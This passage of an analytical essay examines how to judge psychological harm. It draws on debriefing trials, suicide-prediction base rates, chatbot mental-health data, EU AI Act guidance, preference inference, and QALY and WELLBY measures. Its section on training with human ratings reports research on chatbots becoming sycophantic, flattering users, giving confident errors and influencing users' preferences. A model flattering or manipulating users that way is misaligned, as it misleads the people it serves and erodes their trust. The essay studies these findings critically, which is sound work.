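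A much larger trial in Australia was more reassuring in the long term. Midwives offered debriefing to women who had just had an operative birth, and at six months the researchers could not rule out that it had made some of them worse. Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006), in *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, wrote to the women again after four to six years. Of the 1,041 women in the trial, 534 replied, and those who had received debriefing were neither better nor worse off than those who had not.

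There is strong evidence that a single session of individual debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD, but weaker evidence that it causes harm. The evidence of harm rests mainly on two small trials with uneven groups, although those trials had some of the longest follow-ups. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* lists the treatment as potentially harmful, which seems about right. Less is known about group debriefing. A trial with 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission found no difference among platoon members who had a group debriefing, a class on stress, or neither. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, includes four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with significant harm, but finds no consistent benefit overall.

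Many people who received debriefing liked it. In the burns trial, 52% of those who gave an opinion said it had been "definitely useful", but their opinions were unrelated to how they fared. *A review of the literature on debriefing or non-directive counselling* reports a similar pattern after childbirth. Women said that talking to someone about the birth had helped them recover, but the two largest trials found no benefit.

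The women may still have valued the company for its own sake. But nobody who has recovered can observe how she would have felt without the session, and most people recover anyway. In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006), researchers randomly assigned 236 survivors of recent traumatic events to a session about their emotions, a session of information, or no session. Symptoms fell over time in all three groups. A therapist who saw only the debriefed survivors would have seen them improve and might well have credited the session. For the same reason, the meta-analysis of debriefing at work excluded studies without a control group. Their apparent benefits were particularly large and could not be separated from natural recovery.

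Nobody knows why debriefing might do harm. It may make people relive the event once, vividly, and stop before they get used to the memory. Therapists who treat established PTSD also ask patients to recall the event, but they do it repeatedly so that the distress can fade. People who feel ashamed of something they did during the event may find the retelling especially painful. Trying to forget may be a good way to cope, and the Oxford patients' debriefers advised against it. Or the session may teach people to see ordinary distress as the start of an illness. These explanations would call for different remedies, but we can't tell from the trials which are right.

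A careful harm check done before the trials would probably have approved debriefing, because its theory was plausible, its practitioners meant well and its recipients were grateful. The trials revealed a problem because they had a comparison group and some researchers followed participants for a year or more.

### Predicting suicide

Rose and colleagues suggest that health services could screen people after a trauma and treat those who need it, instead of debriefing everybody. This requires predicting who will become ill. Psychiatrists have tried hardest to predict suicide, where the outcome is beyond dispute and someone may die if a warning is missed.

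Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies that had followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor, from personality and psychiatric diagnosis to earlier suicide attempts and biological markers. *Suicide risk assessment* recounts their findings that prediction of suicide risk had not improved in 50 years and that any one factor was only slightly better than chance. The article fairly notes that no therapist relies on one factor. Therapists form an impression from many things at once, and the meta-analysis did not test how accurate such impressions are.

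Suicidal thoughts are a poor guide to which patients will die by suicide, though doctors should still take them seriously. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* brings together several meta-analyses. Among psychiatric inpatients, and among people who had recently left hospital, the odds of suicide were less than three times as high for those who reported suicidal thoughts as for those who did not. Among patients with mood disorders such as depression, the odds were about 1.5 times as high, and that difference might have been due to chance. Part of the explanation may be that some people conceal suicidal thoughts and many others have them without acting on them.

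A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know their risk of suicide over the next few days, but the average follow-up was 9.4 years in the 159 studies that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) analysed in *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors*. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that people often have their first suicidal thoughts years before an attempt but move from thought to action within days or hours. The article sets out a plan for reviewing studies that tried to predict such thoughts and attempts using data from phones and wearable devices, which can at least record people continuously.

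More recent models combine many factors, often with machine learning. This addresses the objection that Franklin and colleagues considered factors one at a time, but the predictions are still poor. *Passive Sensing* cites a systematic review which found that, for most of these models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide later did.

A model can be wrong about 99% of its alarms without being a bad model. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is at risk. A test correctly flags 90% of the people at risk, which is its *sensitivity*, and correctly clears 95% of everyone else, which is its *specificity*. Few psychological tests are that good. If 100,000 people take it, the results are:

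| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The test wrongly flags only 5% of the people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that the false alarms far outnumber the correct ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%.

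The same test's alarms are right much more often where the risk is more common. In a clinic where 1 patient in 20 is at risk, 49% of its alarms would be right. A test's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common the risk is among the people it will be used on.

Although the alarm is right only 1.8% of the time, a person it flags has about 18 times the average risk. Whether that justifies acting depends on the action. A friendly phone call to all 5,085 people flagged may be well worth making to reach the 90 in danger. Detaining all of them in hospital would harm many of the 4,995 who were never in danger. The debriefing trials give reason to doubt that even the phone call is harmless.

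### Chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, some of them about loneliness, delusions or plans to kill themselves. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot harms its users faces every difficulty above, and has far more people to assess and much less time to do it. The evidence so far comes from trials, estimates of how many users are in crisis, and tests of the chatbots' replies.

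*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports a trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with an engaging voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

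People who used a voice chatbot initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who used the text version, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Overall, the people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than the rest.

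That last result can't show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned who got a chatbot with a voice and who talked about what, so differences between those groups are evidence of cause and effect. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may simply talk to it more, or heavy use and loneliness may each make the other worse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but not with having none, which is the baseline a worried parent probably has in mind. It also lasted only four weeks, and harm can appear later. In the burns trial, two-fifths of the people who had PTSD at the end did not yet have it at three months.

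In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. It estimated that 0.15% sent messages indicating possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would mean that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent.

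Percentages this small are very sensitive to detection errors. If an automated detector wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 1,000, the measured rate would be 0.1% even if no user had any symptoms, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI would have to know its detector's false alarm rate very precisely to correct for this. The true number could also be higher because some people hide their symptoms, or lower because some flagged users are writing about a character in a novel.

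The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Some of these people would have been just as ill without it, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. To find out what the chatbot contributed, someone would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it. But by these estimates, if the chatbot made things worse for even 1% of the people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

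The third kind of evidence is how the chatbot replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to define good replies and retrain the model. OpenAI claims that the share of replies that didn't meet its standards fell by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

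Clinicians who judged the replies found a smaller improvement. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. These were different tests, so the numbers needn't match. But the clinicians' figures deserve more weight, because OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then reported how well it did.

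Both tests measure the replies, not their effects on users. A reply can follow expert recommendations and still do no good, or do harm. Debriefing sessions followed expert recommendations too, and a panel of trauma specialists grading them in 1990 would probably have given many of them excellent marks. The tests are most convincing about gross errors. If a chatbot agrees with a user who believes that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, we can conclude that the reply was bad without a randomised trial. The tests are much less convincing about whether a warm, correct reply every night for a year leaves a lonely person better off. Asking users would not settle that question either, since people liked debriefing, and chatbots that learn from their users' ratings can learn to flatter them.

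A test of single replies can also miss what happens over a long conversation. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that it wants the model to respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It also says it has sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, which rates how serious a message is, underestimated the severity. Its remedy is to adjust the thresholds.

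Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more of the people in danger but also produces more false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were at risk, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 720,000 of them and wrongly flag about 40 million other users. Most of those 40 million would lose little if an alarm only added a crisis line number to the reply, but if it ended the conversation or called the police, the false alarms could do more harm than the test prevents.

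### What European law counts as significant psychological harm

Regulators have to act before a model of the mind is available. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. While the law was still a proposal, some people asked for a definition of harm. The European Commission later published guidance on the ban, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

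The guidelines count psychological harm as harm, alongside physical, financial and economic harm, so a company can't defend itself by showing that nobody was physically hurt. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission calls significant harm "nuanced and context dependent". The Commission lists considerations instead of setting a threshold. These include how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, the context, any cumulative effects, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Cumulative effects matter for chatbots because a companion app might do no measurable damage in any one conversation but considerable damage over a year.

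The ban also applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority therefore has to judge what a user would have done without the manipulation, which nobody can observe. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Commission also distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion". An advertisement that openly tries to sell something is therefore not illegal merely because it works.

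A chatbot that causes distress doesn't break this rule unless it also distorts what people do. A chatbot that bluntly tells a user his business plan is hopeless may make him miserable for a week, but it has probably improved his ability to decide. One that plays on a lonely user's fear of abandonment until she stops seeing her friends may well have broken the rule, even if she says she has never been happier. The law is right not to treat all distress as harm or all contentment as safety.

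eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission recommends judging each case separately. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. With so much at stake, companies and authorities will probably argue about the words "reasonably likely". Suppose that a companion app seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. For any one user, significant harm is very unlikely. If the app has ten million users, it is practically certain to harm about 10,000 of them, and an authority would have to decide which of these facts the law is about.

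## Using a person's preferences in place of a model of wellbeing

Anyone checking for harm can leave wellbeing undefined and count an action as harmful if the person prefers the baseline to what the action brings about. An authority that wants to know whether a companion app has harmed a user could try to avoid psychology by asking whether she prefers her life with the app or without it. The violinist's doctor would not need a theory of how much music contributes to a human life, because she could ask him or watch what he does.

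Desire theorists think that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, so for them using a person's preferences is hardly a shortcut. People who hold another theory, or none, can still use preferences as a proxy for wellbeing, as a clinic uses pain scores to estimate pain.

### Why one might defer to preferences

People usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does. A violinist deciding whether to take a drug knows what his quartet means to him and how he feels after a bad night, while his doctor has perhaps fifteen minutes to find out. But she knows more about the drug, so how well his preference reflects his wellbeing depends on what she tells him.

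Deferring to him also shows respect. If he understands the drug and refuses it, most people think the doctor should accept his decision even if she is sure he is making a mistake. This is a good reason to let him decide, but it isn't evidence about harm, because he can have the right to refuse a drug that would have done him good.

Preferences are practical to use because researchers can infer them from what people do, without having to define wellbeing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and AI researchers do this. In one example, economists used Danes' decisions about buying and trading cars to estimate their preferences, then simulated different taxes. They found that cutting Denmark's very high tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would have left most citizens better off by their own estimated preferences.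 In another example, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

### Choices, statements and informed preferences

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices *revealed preferences*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the promise of this approach as letting an observer work out what a person prefers, and even how strongly, directly from their choices.

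But people don't always choose what they prefer. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, imagine Alice, who is choosing among three routes. The first is best for her, but one time in ten she mistakenly ranks the second above it. If a map application ranked the routes as she does and showed her the top two, she would still pick the second a tenth of the time. If it wrongly rated the third route above the second, it would show her the first and third, and she would always pick the first. An assistant that gets her preferences slightly wrong can therefore serve her better than one that shares them, as long as it still shows her the best option.

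Habits can mislead an observer too. Millions of people open Facebook every day, which suggests they prefer having it. But in a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook reported higher wellbeing (Kanwal and Tran, 2026, *Constructive Alignment*).

Asking people directly avoids some of these mistakes, but their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the two rates are equivalent. The violinist might accept a drug if told that 70% of patients can keep playing, but refuse the same drug if told that it makes 30% of them stop.

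Many desire theorists would correct such errors by counting informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi's version also requires the person to reason very carefully and be in a state of mind suited to rational choice, while Peter Railton's asks what the person, if fully informed, would want their actual self to want. Both would discount a refusal based on a false rumour about the drug, but they lose most of the practical advantage of using preferences, because nobody can observe what the violinist would prefer if he were fully informed. His doctor can get a little closer to that preference by letting him try a low dose and then asking him again.

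The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson treat preferences as evidence of wellbeing, but deny that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making them better off. They think preferences are good evidence only when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and are competent to judge them. The violinist's preference about the drug isn't good evidence if he refuses it for the sake of the quartet, hasn't been told whether the dulling wears off, or can't make sense of a 30% risk. A doctor can check these conditions in conversation without a theory of wellbeing, which makes this the most usable version of the proposal.

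### How much a choice reveals

Suppose a short-acting version of the drug wears off overnight, so each evening the man can either take it or play music. He plays on 73 of 100 evenings. How much more does he want the music than the relief?

The usual way to answer this is with a model in which people tend to choose what they prefer but don't always do so. AI researchers call it *Boltzmann rationality*. For two options, its formula is

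probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

- U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two options, meaning here how strongly the person prefers them.
- β is how reliably the person chooses what they prefer. If it is 0 they choose at random, and the larger it is, the more nearly they always pick the option they prefer.

Rearranging the formula gives β × (U(A) − U(B)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. The 73 evenings therefore fix β multiplied by the gap in utility, but neither of them separately:

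| How he chooses | β | Utility of playing minus utility of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessly | 0.1 | 10 |
| Fairly reliably | 1 | 1 |
| Very carefully | 10 | 0.1 |
| Perversely, tending to pick what he likes less | −1 | −1 |

If the neighbours forced him to stop playing and he took the drug every evening instead, each evening of music they prevented could have been worth either 10 points or a tenth of a point more to him than the relief from the drug. If he chooses what is worse for him, stopping him would make him better off.

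More observations help to estimate the size of the gap. If he also chooses playing over television on 95% of evenings, and chooses equally reliably in both cases, the gap between those two options is about three times as large as the first. If one of the options has a known value, an economist can measure the others against it.

Economists usually assume that he also picks the best option on the other 27 evenings, but for reasons that the observer cannot see, such as worse back pain. If so, making him play every evening would harm him on those 27, whereas it would help him if those choices were mistakes. The formula is the same under both interpretations.

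Inferring preferences becomes harder when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. AI researchers call the task of inferring preferences from a series of actions *inverse reinforcement learning*. Imagine that the man practises all week, which always leads to a concert on Saturday. There are at least two ways to explain why he does this instead of resting, if a week of rest scores 0:

| | He dislikes practising | He enjoys practising |
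|---|---|---|
| Week of practice | −2 | +3 |
| Concert | +10 | +5 |
| Total | +8 | +8 |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour because the totals are the same. Rawat and Rust explain that adding value to reaching a situation and subtracting it again once the person is there doesn't change what the person does, as long as the amounts are adjusted when later rewards count for less. But if the concert hall closes, the man who dislikes practising gives it up and loses 8 points a week, while the man who enjoys it carries on and loses only 5.

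Researchers can sometimes settle such questions by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, for example before and after the hall closes. They can also assume that the value of one option is already known in every situation. A harm check requires predictions about new policies, and Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still get those predictions wrong.

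An observer also has to know what the person knew. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that records of decisions, such as healthcare records, may leave out things the decision-maker saw. Good decisions can then look bad, and the inferred preferences can mislead. If a patient's notes omit the rash he got from an antibiotic last year, his refusal to take it again looks like indifference to his infection. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest changes to the record that would make an expert's choices look sensible.

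### Behaviour that fits every preference

Watching someone in more situations can't rule out the perverse explanation in the last row of the table of evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* gives the person's preferences as numbers, and the *planner*, which includes all the person's reasoning and biases, turns those preferences into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

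Their observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching adds nothing. All of these explanations still fit the violinist:

- He has no preferences at all and simply behaves as he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and does it.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the three absurd ones, which are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the man's behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include his biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and a full account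 would have to explain why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine.

Every realistic explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which all the man's preferences are reversed and the planner reverses them back. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a man who loves music and chooses sensibly from one who hates it and chooses perversely. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones is supported only by an informal argument.

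Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must already share some of the assumptions.

Later researchers have mostly chosen assumptions instead of trying to do without them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several options. Listing the known biases will distort the results if one is missing. Learning each person's biases along with their preferences requires some limit on what biases are possible. They favour models of *resource rationality*, which assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like, and its assumptions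 are weaker than near-optimal choice. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if someone doesn't follow the assumed model of choice, the method still produces a well-defined set of preferences, which may not be that person's.

The perverse explanation is rarely a problem in practice, since hardly anyone would object to assuming that a woman who snatches her hand off a hot stove wants it off the stove. Cases are harder when people disagree about what is a preference and what is a failing. A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop may prefer smoking and be embarrassed about it, or he may prefer to stop and be unable to. His behaviour, including what he says, fits both explanations. Taking his cigarettes away would frustrate his preference under the first explanation and help him satisfy it under the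 second. An assumption strong enough to decide between them comes very close to a judgement about what is good for him, which the preference view was supposed to avoid.

### Training on human ratings

Chatbot developers rely heavily on people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick the better of two replies. Developers use these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that scores each reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The reward model typically uses the same formula as the example of the violinist's evenings, with β set to 1, so if people prefer one reply to another 73% of the time, its score is one point higher.

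That one-point difference in score can come from very different groups of people. Every rater might slightly prefer the first reply but sometimes choose the second, or 73% might strongly prefer the first and 27% strongly prefer the second. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, a chatbot that always gives the first reply lets down more than a quarter of people.

People want different things from chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, but only 49% made it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, while others wanted unpopular views. Of those who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. A rater's choice between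 two replies doesn't show why they made it or how much they cared.

Raters also can't reward truthfulness they can't recognise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 conversations that participants in the same survey had with chatbots. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error, such as a made-up book attributed to a real author. Two errors concerned health, including an underestimate of how many women die from pregnancy in the United States. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes.

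The two cases show how training on ratings can go against what people want, but they can't show how often this happens, and nothing links those two users to the people who had asked for truthfulness. A user may sincerely want accurate answers but choose a confident wrong one because it sounds better, and so help train the chatbot to give more answers like it. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught a chatbot inventing things, but few people are experts on most of what they ask about.

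Raters may score flattery highly even when they could have spotted it. AI researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells users what they want to hear. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research that found it in most models, and other research that links it to training on human feedback. They also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. So a developer who makes a model friendlier, as many users ask, may also make it less truthful, even though more users ask for truthfulness than for friendliness.

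Training on raters' preferences can turn a slight preference for flattery into constant flattery. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that praises it to one that lists its faults. The reward model scores the flattering reply about 0.4 points higher. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would then flatter her every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the honest reply.

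The raters also answer within minutes, while the woman may need a year to discover that her plan was bad. Her opinion then would be better evidence of whether the advice harmed her. But if she has spent the year talking to a chatbot that praises everything she does, the chatbot may have changed what she wants from advice.

### Preferences that the action changes

After a year on the drug, the violinist no longer misses playing. Suppose playing is worth 4 points to him before he takes the drug and 1 point a year later. By his preferences before taking it, life without the drug scores 14 and life with it scores 12, so the drug harms him by 2 points. By his preferences a year later, life without the drug scores 11 and life with it still scores 12, so the drug benefits him by 1 point. If a clinic judged its work by asking patients a year later whether they were glad of their treatment, it could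 improve its results with any drug that made patients stop caring about what they had lost.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models a person's preferences as a reward function that an AI system's actions can change. The usual models treat this function as fixed, but here the same person can score the same event differently before and after the system acts. The paper shows that existing training methods can give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. It then compares eight natural definitions of serving a person whose preferences can change, and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

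The definitions differ over which of the person's preferences should count. In Kanwal and Tran's summary, methods that learn from demonstrations favour the preferences people had early on, training on ratings favours those they have after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages them at the moment. Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. The drug fails this test because it is worse than doing nothing by the man's present preferences. Physiotherapy that eased his pain without any drawbacks would pass. But doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in real situations following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Many things that change people for the better would fail, including any school lesson that a ten-year-old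 would rather have missed.

Kanwal and Tran think that trying to prevent all influence is a mistake, since every tool, school and friendship changes what people want. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. The violinist may want relief tonight and still think of himself as a musician. They propose five limits on how a system may change someone:

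- It should not set the layers of a person's preferences against one another.
- The person should still endorse what happened when looking back later.
- It should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should protect the person's ability to choose later.

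The violinist's drug passes the second test, because he will be mildly glad he took it. Whether it passes the third depends on numbers nobody has. If playing would have stayed worth 4 points to him without the drug, the drug shifts that preference by 3 points, which is too much if the limit is 2 and acceptable if it is 5. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the limits, the baseline and how to measure change. They also concede that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For example, a tutor who led the woman who left school at eight to want an education would be changing her preferences a great deal.

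Within these limits, the system is supposed to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which Kanwal and Tran take to include flourishing and satisfied preferences. They acknowledge nobody can observe it directly. Once an action can change the person's preferences, one needs some idea of wellbeing to say which changes are improvements, even though using preferences was supposed to make defining wellbeing unnecessary.

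### Judging an action by the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that better measurement would solve these problems. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and some values can't be placed on a single scale. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, so they can't serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate and agree on them.

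A harm check would then test whether an action breaks the norms of the role. A doctor's role requires her to explain the drug's risks, get the patient's consent and not treat his love of music as a symptom to remove. She can follow these norms without knowing how many points playing is worth to him, or which of his future selves to consult. The norms can also supply a baseline, as when clinical guidelines set the default action in Richens and colleagues' formula.

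But someone can follow every norm of a role and still do harm, as therapists did when they offered debriefing on their profession's recommendation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that limit harm, so the people negotiating those standards will need some way to tell what is harmful. Norms seem better suited to judging whether a doctor acted properly than whether her patient is worse off.

A defender of preferences can also say that medical norms already require doctors to find out what their patients want. Suppose the norm for pain rated at 6 is to prescribe the stronger drug, but the violinist, who fully understands the choice, would rather have the pain and the music. It is hard to see why the norm should take priority over his preference in deciding what is good *for him*. The defender can accept most of the evidence about mistaken choices, misleading questions and flattering chatbots,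 because it shows that people's choices and ratings are poor evidence of what they prefer, not that their preferences don't matter. Alice's choice of route, for example, is a mistake only because she prefers a different route.

This is a strong reply when the person is an informed adult and nobody is trying to change what he wants. It is weaker for the smoker, because people disagree about which of his wants is the real one, and for the woman who left school at eight, because she may prefer her life as it is. It doesn't help a doctor who must choose between two treatments for a six-month-old baby, one of which carries a small risk of deafness. The baby has no preference about hearing, and the doctor can't wait for the baby to grow old enough to form one.

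## Using health and life-satisfaction scores in place of a model of wellbeing

The baby's doctor could rely on other people's opinions instead. Health economists have asked thousands of adults how bad it would be to live with various health problems, and have turned the answers into scores for comparing treatments. Governments also ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone judging an action can use either score as a proxy for wellbeing and count the action as harmful if it lowers the score.

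### Quality-adjusted life years

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health. The weight is 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 count as 8 QALYs.

To find a patient's weight, researchers start with a questionnaire. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are good value for the National Health Service, prefers the EQ-5D. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes this questionnaire, in which patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sets of answers. None of the questions is about hearing, and NICE doesn't recommend any particular measure for children, so the EQ-5D would be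 of little help to the baby's doctor.

Researchers then get a weight for every set of answers from the general public, using a method called *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state of health and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter life in perfect health, then changes the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If ten years in that state are as good as eight healthy years, the weight is 8/10 = 0.8.

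Some people would rather die at once than live in the worst states. The interviewer asks them to imagine ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If someone thinks the twenty years are only as good as six healthy years, the bad years have cancelled out four of the healthy ones, and the state's weight is −4/10 = −0.4.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,200 adults, each of whom valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 states, and researchers used a statistical model to estimate the other weights. The worst possible set of answers has a weight of −0.567, so by the public's weights a year in that state is worse than being dead.

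Researchers in global health often use *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which count losses instead of gains:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with a condition × its disability weight

Here 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 30 years before the standard life expectancy loses 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. The standard life expectancy is the same in every country. DALYs therefore measure loss against a baseline of a long life in full health, much like the default utility that Beckers and colleagues set at being cured. A doctor whose patient dies 30 years early of an incurable disease has not caused that loss. To judge her treatment, one has to subtract the DALYs under it from the DALYs under the alternative.

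The weights also measure health, which is slightly different from wellbeing because a person can be less healthy than her neighbour and still have a better life. Since 2010, researchers have obtained the weights mainly by describing two people to members of the public and asking which is healthier.

### Life satisfaction

The usual survey question in Britain is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer with a whole number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A one-point change for one person for one year is a *wellbeing-adjusted life year*, or WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare a policy's effect on people's lives with its cost. The UK government's main manual for policy appraisal, *The Green Book* (2026), still refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for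 the figure. Asked about updating that guidance in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor cites the 2021 edition and announces no new one.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower estimate starts from the government's existing value of about £70,000 for a QALY. People without health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A QALY is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year, so each point is worth about £10,000.

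Setting the level at which people would be indifferent between living and dying at 1 is a compromise. In a small British study, people put it at about 2. But more people rate their lives at 2 or below than take their own lives, so the Treasury suspected that 2 was too high. A cardinal scale doesn't determine its own zero point, so someone had to choose one before officials could use the scores.

The higher estimate, about £16,000, comes from a study of how satisfaction rises with income. Other studies of income give very different results. MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, calculate that one of the lower estimates of money's effect on satisfaction would value a single point at about £80,000, more than the government's value for a year of life. The less money improves satisfaction, the more of it is needed to make up for a lost point. They prefer the range from £10,000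 to £16,000 mainly because it is consistent with values the government already uses, and they acknowledge that it may be too low. This is a sensible way to keep departments from contradicting each other, but it isn't strong evidence of what a point of satisfaction is worth to people.

### The violinist's two scores

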